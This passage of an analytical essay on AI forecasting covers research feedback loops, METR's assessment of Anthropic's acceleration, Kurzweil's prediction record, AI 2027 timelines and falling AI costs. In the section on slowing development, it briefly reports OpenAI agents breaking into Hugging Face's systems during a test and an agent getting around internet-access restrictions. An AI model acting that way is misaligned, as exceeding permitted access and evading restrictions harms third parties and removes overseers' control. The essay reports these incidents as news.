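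The correction removes about a quarter of the gain, measured on the logarithmic scale that matters for $r$. It would leave an $r$ of 2 well above the threshold of 1, but would reduce Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.8. Davidson invented the numbers, so they aren't evidence that the true value is below 1, but they illustrate that even a modest correction matters when the estimate is so close to the threshold.

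His reply also applies better to companies' internal figures than to published ones. Much of the research Tadepalli draws on covers many years, during which training runs grew by several powers of ten. Inventions whose value depends on scale had far more time to gain value over that period than they do between one year's model and the next.

### Experiments and parallel agents

Tadepalli counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the chips they would need for experiments. He cites Whitfill and Wu, who have studied those chips as a possible bottleneck. If planning, reading and coding take 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 40%, then researchers who think infinitely fast finish the project only 2.5 times as fast. A lab with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips would soon have a large backlog of untested ideas.

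AI researchers could shorten the queue of experiments by choosing them more carefully and stopping failed ones early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given experiment needs. Neither helps as much with ideas that need very large runs to test, because researchers usually use a more efficient method to train a larger model rather than to save compute.

OpenAI's records give some indication of how serious the problem may be. By Naam's account, the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments rise as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the comparison doesn't show whether weak agents or scarce chips limited the number of experiments. Agents may also use tokens to analyse results or improve each experiment,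 which a count of experiments doesn't measure.

Naam also questions how much many AI researchers can achieve together. He notes that Davidson and Daniel Eth's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes an even larger effect, in which doubling research labour raises the rate of software improvement 2.6-fold. In the experiments Naam reviews, larger groups of agents solve many problems faster, but adding agents helps much less on harder ones. The gains often look logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same amount, or flatten even sooner.

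If returns were logarithmic, the feedback could not keep speeding up growth, because the growth rate in the model would be proportional to $(\log S)^l/S^b$, which eventually falls for any positive $b$, however large $l$ is. But Naam's evidence mainly concerns groups of agents working on the same problem, and a research lab has thousands of problems. He agrees that returns can be linear when jobs are independent. How well agents would do at research therefore depends on how much of it they can divide into separate problems, which the experiments don't measure. His argument also assumes that the agents' ability stays fixed, but each new generation of AI researchers would probably be more capable as well as more numerous.

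In the most striking example so far, OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems. That is about a century of continuous work by one agent. The result doesn't settle the question of diminishing returns, because without a similar run using 100 agents, nobody knows how much the other 9,900 contributed.

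### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

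METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the factor to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

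The estimated acceleration also depends on the date at which the data are split. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's own estimates from around the release of Mythos Preview. Splitting the trend at Opus 4.5 gave a 1.86-fold acceleration, and splitting it at Opus 4.6 gave a 4.28-fold acceleration. The second figure depends almost entirely on one jump, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview two months later. METR's split is close to the first of these dates and its data cover several later models, so its result is less sensitive to any one of them.

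Some of those later models are unreleased, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The estimate is lower without them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes its own higher figure to the additional models. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, but leaving them out would hide Anthropic's most recent progress.

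METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, software must have improved much faster than before. Scores on a capability index such as the ECI rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose training compute was growing fivefold a year and software was improving threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in training compute, software would have to improve about 34-fold a year. That is so fast that part of the gain may come from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index. METR warns that the index measures tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

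### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes it about 60% faster.

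The evidence for this share is indirect. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since employees gave them with little thought and making staff 12 times as productive doesn't necessarily make the company 12 times as fast. The interviews suggested that AI helps mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

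Counts of code raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

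Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would be hard to convert into overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's earlier estimate that doubling overall progress through individual productivity would take a gain about ten times the one it then observed. The gains that staff report have not risen nearly that much, yet METR finds that progress has about doubled. Either Anthropic underestimated how much such gains speed up overall progress, or staff reports measure the gains poorly, or more of the acceleration has other causes.

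One of those causes could be ordinary growth in inputs. In the model, a surge in $R$ raises the growth rate whether the extra research comes from AI, new employees or more chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Stable growth in the largest training runs doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute available for experiments. METR's staff saw figures on headcount and compute in several areas of research, so they could have considered this explanation, but readers of the public version can't check how they weighed it.

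### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that METR's full case is stronger than its public one. That is plausible, because METR based its conclusions on more than the benchmark index. But the removed evidence gives readers no reason to be more confident than METR, which saw it and describes its own uncertainty as high.

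METR's record gives some reason to trust that judgement. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

In a second review, published alongside the November assessment, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought it plausible that the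 true figure was higher. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was literally consistent with these numbers, but few readers would have guessed how close they were to 2.

Anthropic hasn't disputed the main findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of its pace.

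A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in late November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR but would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

### Whether faster research sustains itself

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Finding no obstacle within a year is also a much weaker result than finding that $r$ exceeds 1, because diminishing returns make each improvement harder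 than the last even when there is no identifiable barrier.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

Research progress that has doubled in pace could then either slow down or accelerate, and the doubling itself does not show which will happen. Suppose AI has just taken over all research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the rate of progress, and that $b = 1$ and $r = 0.7$. The growth rate then falls in proportion to $S^{-0.3}$, returning to its old level once software has improved tenfold. With $r = 1.2$, the same tenfold improvement would raise the doubled rate by nearly 60%.

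The period before full automation is even harder to interpret. Each task AI takes over adds to research output, so progress can accelerate for years while companies automate more of the work. The acceleration ends when they run out of tasks to automate, unless better software speeds up research enough to sustain it.

In September, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, a far more pessimistic result than Tadepalli's. He also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's internal data now count against that claim, at least at Anthropic, because the faster trend became much clearer with the unreleased models. The data don't refute his estimate of the feedback, which he calls tentative and expects to revise as better data appear.

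Estimating $r$ properly requires knowing how fast research inputs have grown and how much algorithms have improved at a fixed scale of training, and AI companies largely have those data. Davidson asks them to publish the second figure, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all his other inputs combined. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's historical records on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and training compute, but the public report doesn't include enough of them for anyone else to estimate $r$.

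## How dated forecasts have fared

Forecasters publish dates despite gaps in the data, and enough of those dates have passed to check some of the forecasts. Kurzweil, who has one of the longest records, made hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

### Kurzweil's record

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought close enough because he had made the predictions by decade.

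Others have been much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, gave even lower ratings. The predictions for 2019 did worst, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* Kurzweil himself seems to have made no comparable count for that year.

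| Predictions for | Graded by | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Later volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's allowance for late arrivals explains little of the difference. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, his score for 2009 would still be 78%.

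Most of the disagreement is about wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. But he defended his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye by reading it literally, pointing out that he had never said they would be common. The science journalist John Rennie objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil complains about overly literal critics but relies on exact wording when it helps him. Some claims fail whether they are read literally or loosely. Kurzweil maintained that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" in 2009, but a market survey Rennie cites forecast that they would have only about 6% of the non-memory market by 2015.

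The score also depends on how one counts the predictions. In January 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the book. By October he counted 147, and Armstrong counted 172. One passage says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, though local roads are still mostly conventional. Kurzweil got this wrong if it is one prediction, but if it is two, he got the second right, though it says only that local roads hadn't changed much. Many of the other predictions depend on the same hardware trend, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

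In other cases, Kurzweil predicted the right technology but got the date wrong. He expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009. He concedes that none were on sale that June, and the first popular apps appeared at the end of the year. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that Kurzweil's software predictions had held up better than his hardware ones. Several of the software predictions, such as glasses with live captions, came true only shortly before 2020, while carbon nanotube chips were still far off.

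Late arrivals count against Kurzweil more than against most futurists, because he claims that exponential trends make the timing of technology predictable. If computing doubles every year, as he assumed, a technology that arrives ten years late either needed up to a thousand times as much computing as he expected or depended on something other than computing. Armstrong still considers him an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. That seems fair, although nobody has worked out how a well-informed contemporary would have scored.

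In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil stood by his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and said it would probably happen sooner. In the test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. He has a $20,000 bet on the 2029 date with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. He has also kept his other best-known date, 2045 for the singularity.

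Kurzweil's 2029 date is no longer extreme, but hardware has improved more slowly than the forecasts behind it assumed. If the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every two years from its 2022 level, it won't reach the level he forecast for 2049 until around 2100. If he wins his bet, it will be partly because companies spent billions of dollars on computing that he expected to be cheap.

### Sixty years of predicted dates

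A year before Armstrong graded Kurzweil's predictions, he and Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when machines would match human intelligence (*How We're Predicting AI*, 2012). Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years.

They used these data to test the "Maes–Garreau law", the claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts against the law as they defined it, but not against wishful thinking in general. A 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years also hopes to live to see it, but that prediction would count as evidence against the law.

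Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence of a different habit, which is to predict a date soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too late for anyone to check soon.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, has not held up. Katja Grace reported in 2016 that it came from a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. The figure of 34 in 95 does not depend on who counted as an expert.

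Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish goals that mainly take "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from goals that need an insight nobody has had yet. People can predict grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will have a new insight. This distinction applies to arguments from exponential growth, because a forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assumes that only grind is left. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often made this assumption without defending it.

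### AI 2027

The most closely watched recent forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Even Kokotajlo, then, thought the events were about as likely to come later as sooner, and the authors never expected every detail to come true.

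Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have graded their own scenario with more care than most forecasters. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 20 months after publication should happen after about 27 months. The result depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

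By August, the authors estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had correctly predicted the automation of coding in early 2026, and its figure of about six months for China's lag was close to their new estimate of seven. But China had not merged its AI projects into one, and leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed.

The forecasters have moved their own dates both earlier and later. The first milestone they forecast is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is more demanding. It is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human research team without AI.

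| Forecast made | Milestone | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

The first two dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simpler way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so that $u - 1$ is the gain over working without it. If the gain doubles every $T$ months, the time until the speedup reaches 20-fold is

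$$T \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{u - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speedup of 2 and a doubling time of five months, but the evidence allows very different values:

| Present speedup | Doubling time | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (lowest figure in a METR study) | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |

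These dates differ by three years, mostly because nobody has measured the present speedup well. The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that extrapolating coding speedups, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. But the group chose the parameters for all three, and acknowledges it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its existing views.

The November revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, the speedup of research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. AI improved in between, but much of the reversal must come from replacing their own estimates with METR's. Because the forecast moved this far on one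 uncertain measurement, it could easily move back.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the revision a move in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

### Panels, crowds and surveys

Larger groups give much later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such AI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Since the experts' 2050 date splits their 80% chance in half, their forecast implies only about a 40% chance of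 such AI by 2050.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the "first general AI system" has to hold a long conversation without being identified as a machine, assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. In July 2026, the forecast date for such a system was October 2032, and the date for a question with easier criteria and no robotics was August 2028. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind had shortened from about 50 years to about five by 2025, so the forecast wait on the harder question has hardly shortened since then.

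Sarma and colleagues also discuss the 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers, the latest large one as of early 2026. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"), assuming that science continues without major disruption. Their median was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median was 2116, 48 years earlier than in 2022.

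The questions about tasks and occupations should have similar answers, because an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating all labour also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. More likely, people imagine something harder when they think of whole jobs. Rephrasing a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

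| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI does AI research without people | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | Conversation, tests and robotics | 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts survey | Every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
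| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation | 2116 | No major disruption to science |

Different definitions therefore account for some of the disagreement. An AI that can do all AI research on a computer may be unable to repair a roof, so one could consistently expect the first milestone in 2027 and the third in 2047. But some of the disagreement is real. In AI 2027, superintelligence follows automated coding within a year, and it would soon meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition too. The institute's median expert must expect slower progress, and Sarma and colleagues note that people who use the same definitions and data still disagree about dates.

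### Errors in both directions

Experts have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

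Enthusiasts have tended to overestimate what benchmark scores mean in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam observes that influential forecasts imply AI will be doing tasks in 2027 that take people years. But he estimates that OpenAI's agents are still 80% reliable only on research tasks of about 16 minutes. *AI 2027* has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when its scenario began.

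A forecast can make both errors. Someone who had predicted every benchmark score correctly would still have had to guess how much useful work each score represented, which has been at least as hard as predicting the scores.

### If compute growth slows

Most forecasts based on METR's trend assume that its causes will persist. In their 2025 model, Whitfill and colleagues calculated what would happen if growth in compute slowed. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. If training compute grows at the rate $g_C$ and algorithmic efficiency at the rate $g_A$, the growth rate of the horizon is

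$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They estimate it at about 0.45. In their account of algorithmic progress, $g_A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of compute for experiments. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the rate $g$,

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

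Everything in front of $g$ is constant, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14.

To check whether $\varepsilon$ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both, though the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families conclusive.

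A slowdown delays distant milestones most. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 at the old rate arrives in 2030, one year late, while one due in 2032 arrives in 2036, four years late. Using OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the researchers found that AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

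If researchers' labour matters as well as compute, these results change only slightly, and halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if $\varepsilon$ falls as models get larger, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

The model attributes all progress to compute, so METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute counts against it, unless compute for experiments grew faster. The model's dates also look outdated because it starts from a seven-month doubling time. If the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach 167 hours, a working month, by about May 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

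### If people slow it down

Growth can also slow because companies or governments decide to slow it. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

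These pauses show that a leading company will stop work after a serious incident, but they were too short to visibly change the trend. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. A two-week pause delays every later milestone by about two weeks. If time horizons double every four months, that delay shortens them by about 8% at any later date, far less than the error in measuring them. Years of slower growth would have a much larger effect.

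Some people are asking for AI development to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and a second part by early December, with five proposals for legislation. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its base models predict text, which could help the industry control its pace. Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress soon, has called for a pause until AI systems are much safer and more secure. Forecasts like his can become less accurate if people slow down in response to them.

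This possibility makes forecasts harder to grade. Until August 2026, AI 2027 had no agreed position on whether its dates allowed for government intervention. It now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. That is clearer, but if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and companies have paused for part of the year, the forecasters could say that their condition was not met. A reasonable rule would be to extend the deadline by the length of any pause and then count the forecast as right or wrong.

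## Who gains from exponentially cheaper computing

The last premise of the argument from exponential growth is that the gains reach people broadly, and economic history gives this some support. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators have kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from new technology (its benefit beyond its cost) since the Second World War, and that the rest went to everyone else.

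Innovators keep so little because their advantage starts small and doesn't last. Nordhaus estimated that they capture about 7% of the benefit at first and that competition then erodes their profits by about 20% a year, while the benefit itself continues. If one discounts future years at a rate $r$, their share of the whole benefit is

$$0.07 \times \frac{r}{r + 0.20}$$

which comes to about 2.2% when $r$ is 9%.

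Nordhaus applied this to the dot-com boom. In his example, faster productivity growth in the "new economy" adds about $75 billion of surplus a year at first. If companies could keep 90% of it, their value would rise by $6 trillion, close to how much it actually rose between 1995 and 2000. Nothing in the post-war record suggested that companies could keep nearly that much.

People have also taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

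But Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average, and some companies keep far more. The other 98% is a single figure for everyone who isn't an innovator, including both a bank that saves a billion dollars on programming and a programmer who loses a job.

### What a fixed capability costs

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that it has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing did and 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries.

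In their main example, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 1/725 of the price, by the figures in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). This isn't typical, since a 13-fold annual fall would make the price only about 47 times lower after 18 months. The decline also slows with time. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that prices on the five benchmarks initially fell 66% a quarter, but only 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year.

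*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall using a different measure. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and found that, at constant capability, list prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the gain came from new models that were more capable than their predecessors and cost about the same, so customers who never switch models get very little of it.

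Much of the difference between the two results comes from which models each one counts. Roodman follows the cheapest option at each moment, while Zhu gives equal weight to every listing, including models that hardly anyone uses. A related index by Zhu, covering 56 models with usage data for 2025, fell about sevenfold a year, or 21-fold when weighted by usage. Roodman also measures the cost of answering a question, which falls if a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu's data on the cost of completed tasks are too sparse to show whether that cost fell, and they include only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier.

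Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. Six of the nine that Zhu could test showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. Without those six, the estimated annual fall in price is only about 30%, and the results from two of the three methods are consistent with no fall. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, but the estimated distances between them changed, and a price index depends on those distances. Zhu's index also didn't fall between January and July 2026, though the uncertainty ranges from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

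### Why the best models get dearer

The price of a fixed capability is falling, but the price of the best available capability has risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold.

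| What the buyer wants | Source | Change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed score, by the cheapest route | Roodman | Falls 13-fold |
| A fixed score, from cost-efficient models | Gundlach and colleagues | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| A token at constant capability | Zhu | Falls 40% |
| A token from the same model | Zhu | Falls 7% |
| The best score available | Gundlach and colleagues | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

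The best models cost more because they are larger and reason for longer. Suppose this year's best model answers a question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs one cent. A year later, a small model gives an equally good answer for a tenth of a cent. The new best model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 10,000 of them to reach a better answer, so that answer costs five cents. The best available answer is now five times as expensive as it was a year earlier, even though the best model's price per token has halved and an answer as good as the old one costs a tenth as much.

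Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. Progress in mathematics and software engineering depended much less on higher spending, possibly because reinforcement learning improved models without making them more expensive to run.

Redwood Research finds a similar pattern in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Even when it excludes AI runs that cost more than a set fraction of human labour, the task length still doubles about every three months. But AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make it look more affordable than it is. Epoch AI adds that a high cost per use may not last, because the price of any given capability soon falls. AI therefore quickly becomes cheap for someone who needs last year's capability, while a company that has to match a competitor's use of the best model may see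 its costs rise every year.

### Weak links

Cheaper computing raises output only as far as it can be combined with the other inputs production needs. Suppose a company spends half its budget on paperwork and half on deliveries, and every delivery needs the same amount of paperwork. If AI makes the paperwork free, the company can move that money into deliveries and at most double them. Deliveries, which economists call a weak link, then limit output, so a thousandfold improvement in AI has nearly the same effect as a millionfold one.

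The limit is looser if the company can change how it works, for example by using better planning to make each journey more productive. Let $s$ be computing's original share of costs and $k$ the factor by which it gets cheaper. As in Tadepalli's model of research, $\sigma$ is the ease of substitution, here between computing and other inputs. The output that a fixed budget buys then rises by a factor of

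$$\left[s\,k^{\sigma-1} + 1 - s\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

or by $k^s$ if $\sigma$ is exactly 1. If computing starts as half of costs and becomes a thousand times cheaper:

| $\sigma$ | Increase in output | Computing's new share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2-fold | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.8-fold | 3% |
| 1 | 32-fold | 50% |
| 1.5 | 266-fold | 97% |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how cheap computing becomes. If it is above 1, output can grow without limit, and computing makes up a growing share of the economy.

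Nordhaus used this distinction in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) to test whether computing was about to cause explosive growth. If it was, the share of income going to capital should be rising, information technology should make up a growing share of that capital, and productivity growth should be accelerating. Most of his tests failed. A few shares were moving in the predicted direction, but too slowly to reach the critical point for many decades. His data predate language models, and $\sigma$ may be higher for a machine that can write and plan than for one that mostly stores and calculates. His tests are still useful because they measure effects across the economy and don't depend on benchmark scores.

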